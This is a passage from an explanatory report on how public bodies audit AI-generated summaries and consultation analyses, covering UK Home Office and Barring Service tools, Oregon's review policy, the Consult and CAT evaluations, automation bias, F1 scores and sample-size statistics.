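# Auditing AI output in public institutions: what routine checks detect and how much of the efficiency gain they cost

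## What it means to audit AI output in a public institution

Auditing AI output means checking what an AI system has produced, such as a summary, a classification or a draft letter, against the documents it worked from. Public bodies now use language models to condense case files, group public comments and look up policy. The models sometimes invent or omit information, and the consequences often fall on a claimant who never sees the document, so someone has to check the output. But checking takes staff time, which is usually what the institution brought in the AI to save.

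The Disclosure and Barring Service is the UK body that decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers send it referrals about staff who may pose a risk, and a caseworker reads the evidence and decides what to do next. In October 2026 the service disclosed that a language model now writes a summary of each referral that arrives through its online portal, with citations to the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes the service's figures: about 1,200 referrals a month for a triage team of about 16, or three or four a day for each caseworker. The service's listed safeguards against inaccuracy include "mandatory human verification and QA sampling", which are two different kinds of check and cannot replace each other.

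Suppose page 41 of a file mentions an earlier complaint about the same person, and the summary leaves it out. A caseworker who compares the summary with the file before relying on it is doing a *pre-use review*. A caseworker who skims may not notice the gap, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The omission is then an *escaped error*, one that remains in the output after checking and reaches the person who relies on it. The service's automated checks may not catch it either. They test whether each statement follows from the passages the model retrieved, and Illingworth points out that a summary can pass them while missing a whole page.

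Some weeks later, a quality team might compare a few dozen finished summaries with their files to estimate how often the tool gets things wrong. This is an *output audit*. To mark a summary wrong, the team needs a *reference answer*, the answer it treats as correct. Summaries have no answer key, so someone has to read the file and decide what mattered in it. If that person reads the AI's version first, they may overlook page 41 too. One remedy is *blind review*, in which the reviewer does the task without seeing the AI's answer.

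The choice of files matters as much as the marking. The team can use a *random sample*, drawn by chance, to estimate the error rate across all 1,200 referrals. A *targeted sample* of files that look risky, such as the longest ones, will turn up more errors per check but does not by itself give the overall rate. A rate measured in October may no longer hold in March because the cases, the rules or the model have changed. This change in the error rate is called *drift*.

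### Four activities under one name

People use the word "audit" loosely for four activities, and a public body can do one of them well while neglecting the rest.

| Activity | Who does it | When | On what material | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Developers and specialist staff | Before staff rely on the tool, and again after a major change | Invented, old or pilot cases | Is the tool good enough to start using? |
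| Pre-use review | Usually the official who will use or send the output | Every time, before use | One output and its source documents | Is this output fit to use? |
| Output audit | Ideally, staff who had no part in the cases | At regular intervals | A sample of finished outputs with their source documents | How often are the outputs wrong? |
| System audit | An inspectorate, an audit office or a separate internal team | At approval, periodically, or after complaints | Contracts, test results, instructions to the model, training records, logs | Does the institution choose and supervise the system properly? |

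The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has had to deal with all four over a single tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that technical specialists read every AI summary in the 2024 pilot before a decision-maker could use it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers also re-examined a sample of the asylum decisions and found about the same quality with the tool as without it. This second result is limited evidence about the quality of the summaries, because a decision-maker who had read the whole transcript could decide soundly despite a bad summary. The specialists had also already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the comparison could not show what harm those would have done.

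The tool went live in April 2026. Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* (2026) that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover interviews and decisions. The requirement to read all the evidence in effect makes every decision-maker a reviewer of the tool's summary before it is used, although their task is to decide the claim, not to assess the summary.

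In the output audit that followed, specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed there as well, which is 15% of the sample. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, the digital rights campaigners who gathered these figures, puts the share of summaries checked at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases in the period. It also concludes that the error rate is higher in live use than in the pilot.

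That conclusion is less certain than the figures make it look. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's marking rule, under which a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score there cannot fail it. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. The 9% and the 22% therefore come from different standards, and an asylum summary with an omission like the one on page 41 could pass the live audit. It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203, so nobody outside the department can safely extend the result to the other cases. Still, 15 or 22% is a high failure rate among the summaries that people read, and staff reported just seven failures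 through the department's error inbox over the same four months.

No system audit has happened yet, and the Home Office plans no independent one because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. In October 2026 the borders inspector asked the campaigners for more information while planning next year's topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department replied that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. An inspector, like the audit offices that already report on government AI, could examine what a sample of summaries leaves out, such as the model's instructions and the training of staff who use it.

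### Sign-offs, certificates and hand-picked files

An officer who signs off every AI draft in ten seconds is formally doing pre-use review, and the log will record that a human reviewed every draft. In ten seconds the officer can notice a blank page or a wrong name at the top, but can't open the case file to check the draft against it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a test that fits this officer quite well. In ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment software, it asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one of its cases, a hiring manager was trained to review every candidate's score but only glances at the candidates the software marked "red" before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections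 as solely automated decisions. This legal category is narrow. Under the draft guidance in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), it covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a summary would probably fall within it if that were the whole of the deliberation, but probably not if they then read the file and decided the case on the evidence.

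An institution can measure what the ten-second review achieves by auditing random samples of drafts at two points. A sample taken before the officer's review gives the model's error rate, and a sample of drafts as released gives the rate of errors that remain. If the two rates are about the same, the officer is catching almost no errors, regardless of what is recorded in the log.

A vendor's accuracy certificate counts as testing before deployment. The vendor, or someone it pays, has usually run the test, using its own definition of an error and cases that may look nothing like the agency's. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises the care of hospital patients, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. In 2024 the company settled with the Texas attorney general, whose office had alleged that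 the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied any wrongdoing and argued, Healthcare Dive reported, that the industry has no common standard for classifying such errors. That defence is reasonable, but the lack of a standard is also a good reason for a buyer not to rely on the advertised rate. A buyer could not easily test the rate either, because at the Barring Service's 1,200 summaries a month, a tool with one severe error in 100,000 would produce one about every seven years.

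Suppose a team picks 50 of its own files each month and checks them. This has most of the features of an output audit, including real outputs, source documents and a fixed schedule. But the result will overstate the error rate if the team picks its hardest files and understate it if the team picks tidy ones, and an outsider cannot tell which has happened. This can happen without any cheating, because the files nearest to hand tend to be complete and closed. The team may still learn a good deal from the mistakes it finds, but to get an error rate it should have someone else choose the 50 files at random.

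### Oregon's rule of June 2026

The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) sets out what a human reviewer of AI output must do. It took effect on 16 June and applies to most state agencies. It covers generative AI, which produces new content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with limited human intervention. It excludes the rule-based and statistical systems that agencies have run for many years.

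The instructions for reviewers are in the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page attachment. "Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for keeping a person involved in an automated process. Oregon considers the requirement met when a responsible person has confirmed that the facts are right and that the output suits its purpose, and is prepared to answer for it. For low-risk internal uses the state asks for a quick read-through and a check of the critical facts, meaning those that could do damage if they were mistaken. It names them:

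- names, dates, amounts and thresholds
- policy references or citations
- conclusions or recommendations, if there are any

This list is more usable than a bare instruction to review, since a reviewer can finish it in minutes and a supervisor can ask whether it was done. But it covers only what is already in the output, so a reviewer could verify every item and never learn of page 41.

Oregon also requires little proof of review. For many uses it accepts an ordinary approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket. Keeping a review log is optional, and so is checking it later, so an officer who spends ten seconds on a review would often leave the same record as a careful one.

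Oregon goes further for repetitive batch work, where "sampling may constitute sufficient human review". Its example is AI-assisted software that turns scanned pages into text. The clause lets an agency replace pre-use review with something close to an output audit. Reading 100 pages out of 10,000 can give an estimate of how often the software misreads, but it doesn't catch errors in the other 9,900, which go out unread. That may be sensible for scanned forms. However, the attachment doesn't set a sample size, a selection method or an error rate at which the agency must stop and read everything, so a team that checked 50 hand-picked files would seem to comply.

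A barring referral would presumably not count as low-risk, and Oregon intends to ask for more where an AI use could affect people's rights or safety. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) include a testing plan with pass/fail gates, a monitoring plan and triggers for retesting when the model or the process changes, though in June the state was still working out the specifications. Vendors whose tools handle sensitive data must supply a third-party certification and grant audit rights, so the agency need not rely on the certificate alone. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) also provides a modest form of system audit, in which each agency assesses the risks of a proposed use and the state's IT office then reviews it.

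### What the checking costs

*Audit overhead* is the staff time and money that an institution spends on checking, including setting up the check and correcting the errors it finds. Pre-use review adds to this overhead with every output, while an output audit of 200 summaries takes roughly the same time and money whether the agency produced 1,000 or 10,000 that month.

In the Home Office pilot, decision-makers with the summary got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Illingworth observes that this was time spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. If decision-makers read everything as closely as before, much of the saving should disappear. Some might remain, because pilot users said the summary reminded them what a claim was about, which could speed up a second reading.

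Institutions often cannot yet quantify their overhead. The Home Office concluded that it needed a larger sample to judge the asylum tools' value for money. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, requires human review of any AI-generated content that informs its own audit work. But GAO acknowledges in its *AI Strategy* (2026) that it still has to develop processes for tracking the costs and benefits of its AI.

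How much checking overhead is justified depends on the harm an escaped error would do. GAO uses software to group public comments by theme, and one comment under the wrong heading does little damage. A missed complaint in a barring referral could put a child at risk. The *break-even error cost* is the downstream cost of one escaped error at which the AI tool stops saving anything.

After a year of clean audits, a manager will reasonably want to check less. In *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office warns that evaluation "isn't about proving it works once" and asks teams to keep asking what happens when things change. Drift is a reason never to stop checking entirely, but it doesn't determine whether next year's sample should be 200 summaries or 20. The manager still has to decide how much checking is worth the effort, and whether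 the need for it falls as a good record builds up.

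## How a sample check is carried out: AI analysis of public consultations in the UK

When the UK government plans to change a policy, it often publishes its proposals and invites anyone to comment. It runs around 600 of these public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors read the free-text answers, list the recurring themes and record which themes each answer mentions. Two AI tools now do much of this sorting, and their makers have published enough detail for an outsider to follow a check from the first sample to the final score.

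Consult, the more widely used of the two, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping*, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. A language model first reads the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes, which policy officials edit. The model then takes the responses one at a time and marks the themes that apply to each, a step called *mapping*.

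### One consultation, three rounds of checking

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the British benefits system, consulted on reforming health and disability benefits. Before using Consult on the full set of responses, it wanted evidence that the mapping was good enough. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the test. It took place before deployment, but an output audit would follow the same steps.

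Each of the 125 reviewers saw responses on screen with Consult's ticks beside them, added or removed ticks where they disagreed, and saved the result. In the first phase, two people did this independently for 1,000 responses to each of the 17 questions, which showed how far two people differ on the same task. Policy experts then commented on the themes again. In the second phase, while the consultation was still open, a single reviewer checked each of 5,000 responses per question, or every response received if there were fewer. After it closed, reviewers checked 200 responses per question.

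| Phase | Responses checked | Comparison | Identical mappings | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | One reviewer with another | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

The last phase was a test for drift. People who answer on the final day may raise different points from those who answer in the first week, and officials had drawn up the themes before the late answers arrived. The score did not fall, which is reassuring. The test would be more sensitive to drift if it used only late responses, but it is unclear from the evaluation whether it did.

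The sample is large enough that sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.813 to 0.818 for the single-review score. It is harder to determine what the score measures.

### How F1 works

F1 combines *precision*, the share of the tool's ticks that are right, and *recall*, the share of the right themes that the tool ticked.

Imagine a claimant who writes that losing a payment would mean going without heating, that the assessments are humiliating, and that taking a part-time job feels too risky. The reviewer ticks "financial hardship", "assessment process" and "barriers to work". Consult has ticked only the first two. Both of its ticks are right, so precision is 2/2, or 1. It found two of the three themes, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

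F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool can't score well by ticking every theme. If the list had 15 themes and Consult ticked them all, recall would be perfect but precision might be only 0.2. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.6, but F1 would be 0.33.

The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and then average the results, which gives a mean of 0.816. Reviewers left 73% of the mappings unchanged, and each of those scores 1, so the other 27% must average about a third. (This is approximate because the evaluators leave out responses to which nobody assigned a theme.) Consult's mappings were usually exactly right by the reviewer's standard, but the ones reviewers changed were often very different from the corrected versions.

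Omissions lower Consult's score here, unlike in the Home Office's marking of asylum summaries, and they were the main fault that reviewers found. Reviewers added 19,047 ticks and removed 6,498, so about three quarters of their corrections were for themes Consult had missed. But F1 gives every theme the same weight, so missing a complaint about waiting times lowers the score as much as missing a warning that a change could put someone in danger.

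Officials mostly use the order of the themes, which the errors changed little. Themes moved by half a place on average between Consult's ranking and the reviewers', and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. The comparison left out themes found in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so it doesn't show how Consult handles rare but serious points.

### What counts as the right answer

The reference answer in this test is whatever the reviewer saved. The Incubator for AI acknowledges in a footnote that "there is nothing saying the reviewer label is 'correct'". It therefore compares Consult's score of 0.816 with the agreement between two reviewers, which was 0.710, and concludes that the mapping is at least as good as a human process.

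"As good as a person" is a weaker claim than "correct", because two people can agree when both have missed the same sarcasm. Reviewers also disagree more when themes overlap or have vague names. This lowers the human score that the tool is compared with, so a tool of unchanged quality looks better.

DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record published in May 2025, describes an earlier and much smaller test in which two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions by theme. A senior adviser supplied what they felt was the correct answer, which served as the reference. The AI matched the reference 62% of the time, which was also how often the two advisers chose the same themes as each other. By that comparison the tool looks as consistent as the advisers, but the advisers matched the reference on 70 to 73% of the themes, more often than the tool did.

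That version ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current tools. The advisers also made mistakes that the tool did not. In 29 of 1,200 cases, they skipped all or part of a response, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the method. The senior adviser's answer was still one person's opinion, but the department would have relied on it anyway, so it is a more useful reference than that of a second reviewer picked from a pool of 125.

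### When reviewers can see the tool's answer

Throughout the DWP test, reviewers started from Consult's ticks, and this can inflate their agreement with the tool. A reviewer may accept a tick that seems reasonable but that they would not have made themselves, or miss an absent theme because the screen looks finished. Experiments on automation bias, covered in a later section, measure how strong this tendency is.

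The headline finding that Consult was more similar to the reviewers than they were to each other is also weaker than it sounds, because two people who edit the same draft will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other. If two reviewers each change 20% of Consult's mappings, and choose which ones to change independently, each agrees with Consult 80% of the time, but both leave its mapping unchanged on only 64% of responses (0.8 × 0.8). They agree with each other a little more than 64% of the time, because they sometimes happen to make the same change. The same pattern can occur with a poor draft if the reviewers are hasty.

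The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers both blind tests and live pilots of the tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. CAT does the same job as Consult, but it runs the model several times and decides each theme by majority vote. In the blind tests, people labelled the responses without seeing CAT's answer. In the live pilots, which the department calls "non-blind", social researchers corrected the themes CAT had assigned.

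| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found when drawing up the list | 75% | 90% |
| Mapping: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Mapping: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mapping: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Responses in the mapping test | 9,098 | 720 |

Nearly all of the difference in mapping is in precision. In the blind tests, on average 29% of the themes that CAT assigned to a response were ones that people had not chosen. When the researchers could see CAT's themes, they rejected only about 4%. That is the pattern to expect if people accept plausible themes that they would not have chosen themselves.

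Anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement, can't explain the whole gap, because the two tests differed in other ways. They used different questions, and the department improved the tool over the course of the testing. In the mapping pilots, CAT also used a list of themes that it had largely generated and officials had then revised, whereas in the blind tests people had written the list. The department did not isolate the effect of anchoring, which would have required giving the same responses to two groups of reviewers and showing the ticks to only one.

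While preparing reference answers, two researchers separately coded 50 responses to one question. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For two further questions, they saved time by coding one question each and then reviewing 10% of the other's work, about 20 responses. Agreement rose to 0.99. This was not a planned comparison, and the later questions may have been easier, but it looks as if people readily agree with a finished answer, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

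In the blind tests, how well CAT compared with people depended on who those people were. For eight of the eleven questions, the reference answers came from paid online workers. Three of them labelled each response, and a theme counted as present if at least two had ticked it. This rule keeps one worker's mistake out of the reference answers, but it also drops any point that only the most careful worker noticed. On all eight questions, CAT agreed with the individual workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. This is better evidence than the equivalent DWP result because the workers had not seen CAT's answers. On the question that the department's own researchers coded, they agreed with each other more (0.77) than CAT agreed with them (0.60). Fifty responses to one question are too few to settle much, but this was the evaluation's only blind comparison between CAT and two trained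 researchers who had worked separately.

### Campaign responses and the water review

A campaign website also gathered responses to the DWP consultation, and the Incubator for AI separately tested Consult on three of its free-text questions. In the double-review phase, with 1,000 responses per question, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single-review phase, with 500 responses per question, Consult scored about 0.86.

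Scores do not normally double between two rounds of the same test. The evaluation reports that performance "improved markedly" and calls the results sufficiently encouraging, but it doesn't say what changed. The list of themes may have improved. Policy experts commented on it between the phases of the main consultation, and the campaign test had the same structure. If the first list fitted the campaign answers badly, a better one would raise all the scores, including those for agreement between reviewers. Alternatively, the second group of reviewers may have made fewer corrections. Only one reviewer checked each response in that phase, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured again, and more lenient reviewers would raise the tool's score just as a more accurate tool would.

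The low first score is evidence that reviewers don't simply approve whatever is on the screen, since they overruled Consult heavily when they thought it was wrong. But the evaluation goes too far when it compares the 0.86 with the earlier agreement between people and suggests that Consult may surpass it. Having a second person review even 100 of the later responses would have helped considerably to settle whether it does.

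Campaigns can supply most of the responses to a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through four campaigns. It used Consult to help find themes in the open-text answers, and its policy experts themselves read the long submissions from companies, regulators and charities.

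The UK government's press release about that work, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, compares Consult with two groups of experts. Consult matched at least one group in nearly 83% of cases, and the two groups matched each other in 55%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one.

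That advantage can be estimated by replacing Consult with a third group of experts, no better than the others, that agrees with each of them 55% of the time. If those matches were independent, the third group would disagree with both in about 20% of cases (0.45 × 0.45) and agree with at least one in about 80%. In practice the matches would cluster on the easy responses, so the figure would be somewhat lower. Most of the gap between 55% and 83% therefore comes from counting a match with either group as agreement. The F1 scores in the notes to the press release give a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult still comes out ahead, but by a modest margin.

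### Themes missing from the list in Scotland

Consult was first used on a live consultation earlier in 2025, when the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as injected fillers. Because it was the first, officials manually reviewed all of the roughly 2,000 responses, as the UK government announced at the time. Six reviewers divided up the responses, so each had one reader, who again started from Consult's ticks.

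*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76, with 60% of mappings unchanged. There was no second reader, so the human benchmark came from an earlier evaluation, in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. Consult did slightly worse than a person by that measure, but a benchmark from another consultation doesn't show how much the six Scottish reviewers would have disagreed with each other.

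Both Consult and the reviewers could choose "Other" for a reason that fitted no listed theme. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to record negative comments, but others marked real themes that nobody had listed. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded no clear one. Like the missing page 41, this is an omission, and it is arguably worse for the respondent than a wrong theme because their argument isn't counted at all.

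The reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. In the DWP consultation, policy officials worked from a long list, and reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as containing something the themes didn't cover, compared with 14% in Scotland. The two consultations' topics were too different to attribute the whole improvement to the longer list, but the change was sensible and took little effort.

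The Scottish results also show that errors were concentrated in particular themes. On one question, Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277, while the reviewers assigned A to 250 and B to 329. Correcting the errors therefore swapped the top two themes. Scattered errors mostly cancel out in a ranking, but these all favoured A over B. A team that counts corrections by theme could spot such a problem after the first few hundred responses and rewrite the theme's description. It would miss the problem if it tracked only the overall F1 score.

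### Tests for bias

A tool that performs well on average can still perform badly for one group, for instance if it handles unpolished English poorly. For a consultation about disability benefits, the Incubator for AI compared results for respondents who reported a health condition or disability with results for those who didn't. Reviewers changed 27.0% of the mappings for the first group and 27.6% for the second, and the F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815. In both groups, 4.4% of answers fitted none of the themes. The rate was 5.8% among people who preferred not to say, but the evaluators judged the difference too small to matter in practice.

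These samples are large and the figures nearly identical, so a big difference in the correction rate is unlikely. The test could still miss a problem, because the reviewers had seen Consult's ticks when they made their corrections. If Consult misread a certain way of writing and the reviewers accepted the misreading, the rates would stay equal. The test also treats disabled people as one group. Someone with a bad back and someone with a learning disability may write very differently, and a problem affecting only people with learning disabilities would be hidden in the average.

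The Department for Transport avoided the first of these by drawing on its blind tests. It ran a regression, which separates the influence of several factors, on 3,612 responses to three questions to see whether F1 varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. Together these factors explained almost none of the variation. F1 was about 0.03 higher for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents. It was about 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

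The test's weakness is that all the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys, so they could all read instructions and type answers in English. Only 7 had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse. A language model might be expected to do worst for groups like these, and the department accepts that it cannot rule out bias. The department also did not test how the themes were drawn up. A list of themes could leave out what one group cares about most, even if everyone's answers were mapped to it with equal accuracy.

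### Checking only a share of the output

In Scotland, officials reviewed every mapping before relying on it. Makinson and colleagues found that the reviewers were keen to check only a share of responses in future, but wanted more confidence in the mapping first.

The Department for Transport has already gone further by making a formal check of CAT's mapping optional. It asks staff to concentrate on writing up the results and on the list of themes, which they revise after reading a random sample of responses. There is a good argument for this. A missing theme affects every response that raised it, while a few mapping errors hardly alter a report that uses phrases like "a dominant view" instead of exact percentages. Exact percentages never represented the public anyway, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation.

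However, the department bases this choice partly on its mapping scores, and the blind score of 0.75 supports it less well than the non-blind score of 0.93. The department also found that small changes in CAT's instructions affected the results, and it had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it changed models. A team that skips the optional check on a new consultation is relying on scores from other questions and possibly from an older model.

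*AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), by the British innovation charity Nesta, describes small-group discussions of Consult with 144 people. Of these, 85% called human oversight a necessary safeguard, and one participant said the "weightiness of the decision" should determine how large a sample people check. By that standard, a consultation on cutting disability benefits would need a larger sample than one on booking driving tests.

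## What a sample of a given size can and cannot reveal

The number of outputs a team should check depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. Assume for now a reviewer who never misses an error. If a tool gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, one output drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

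1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 1% of the Barring Service's summaries leave out something serious. A random sample of 100 would contain at least one of these faulty summaries 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. A team that checks 100 and finds no serious omissions cannot confidently rule out a 1% error rate, because more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

| True error rate | 50 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
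|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

*Chance that a random sample contains at least one error*

### What a clean sample supports

The team doesn't know p, but after a clean sample it can find the error rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n clean cases, the team can claim only that the error rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 clean summaries the limit is 1%, so almost 12 of each month's 1,200 referrals could still have bad summaries.

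In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, uses the rule to work out when someone could justify not checking at all. In one example, a missed error takes ten hours to fix and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find one. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and it takes 352 error-free drafts to show that the rate is lower.

Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a bad reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for reactions as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in audits too. To be 95% sure of seeing a fault that occurs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who misses half the errors has to read 119 cases instead of 59, by the calculation in *Automated Transcript Analysis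 for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026).

A team also has to say what it is counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude 2, an old model. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and judged its answers to four of them harmful, which supports a rate from 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, and the report doesn't include the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to a user. An agency would have the same problem if it reported errors per sentence when a claimant receives a whole letter.

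The team does not have to fix the sample size in advance. Election auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough, and some inspection plans require less checking after a run of good results. But both approaches depend on rules set beforehand, which later sections describe.

### Large and small caseloads

The Home Office checked 203 asylum summaries, or 0.3% of the total by the campaigners' estimate. That share sounds negligible, but it has almost no effect on precision. The 95% margin of error for a random sample is roughly

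1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the size of the caseload does not appear in it. If the 203 were a random sample, which is unclear, the 15% failure rate would have a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, whether the department had produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000.

The number of cases starts to affect the margin of error once the sample is a large part of the caseload. The margin is then multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the caseload and n is the sample size. This factor is 0.999 for a sample of 203 from 70,000 cases and 0.89 for 203 from 1,000. If auditors check nearly every case and find no errors, few can remain in the rest. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

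This helps small agencies less than they might hope. For example, two agencies might use the same drafting tool, which saves 20 minutes a letter, and both want to show an error rate below 1%. Each audit check takes 30 minutes.

| | Large agency | Small agency |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a year | 100,000 | 600 |
| Clean letters needed | 299 | 235 |
| Share of letters checked | 0.3% | 39% |
| Hours the tool saves | 33,333 | 200 |
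| Hours spent on the audit | 150 | 118 |

Checking takes less than half a percent of the time the large agency saved, but more than half of the time the small agency saved. The small agency could check fewer letters if it accepted a weaker claim, since finding no errors in about 60 letters would support an error rate below 5%. It could also pool its results with those of other agencies that use the tool, although their letters may be easier or harder.

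### Errors in a small group of cases

Suppose 2% of referrals include a handwritten statement, and the tool gets half of those wrong but only 1% of the others. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2%, so the tool is about 98% accurate overall but too unreliable to use on referrals with handwritten statements. A random sample of 100 would include two such referrals on average. More than a third of samples that size would contain no errors from that group, and many of the rest would contain only one, which would look like an isolated mistake.

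The remedy is to *stratify*, or divide the cases into groups and draw a random sample from each. A failure this bad is then easy to find, because a sample of ten handwritten referrals would contain at least one error 99.9% of the time. Showing that a group is safe takes many more checks. To claim an error rate below 1% for handwritten referrals alone, the team needs about 300 clean ones, as many as for the whole caseload. The service would receive only 24 a month, so the team would have to read every one for about a year. With ten groups, the total rises to 3,000 checks.

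Stratifying also requires a record of which group each case belongs to before drawing the sample. If the service doesn't note which files contain handwriting, the team can't sample them separately. The team can't stratify by a characteristic nobody has thought of, either.

When an agency cuts its sample, estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of tax returns each year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS reduced that sample from about 14,000 returns to 4,000 because its resources were shrinking. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, fell from more than 2,500 to under 500 a year. Cutting a group's sample to a fifth makes its margin of error about 2.2 times as wide.

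### Combining random and targeted samples

The IRS has also long run targeted audits of returns that look likely to owe more tax. It does not use them to estimate total underreporting, because they would make taxpayers in general look far less honest than they are. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of both collecting tax and estimating total underreporting with one sample. When they always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, they collected plenty of tax but got a badly biased estimate of the total. Adding even a small number of randomly chosen returns greatly reduced the bias.

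To remove the bias altogether, the auditor gives every case a known chance of selection, above zero, and then counts each selected case as 1 divided by that chance. Suppose the Barring Service's 1,200 monthly referrals include 100 very long files. The team checks 50 of the long files and 50 of the other 1,100:

| | Cases | Checked | Each counts as | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
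| Long files | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Other files | 1,100 | 50 | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 1,200 | 100 | | 11 | 42 |

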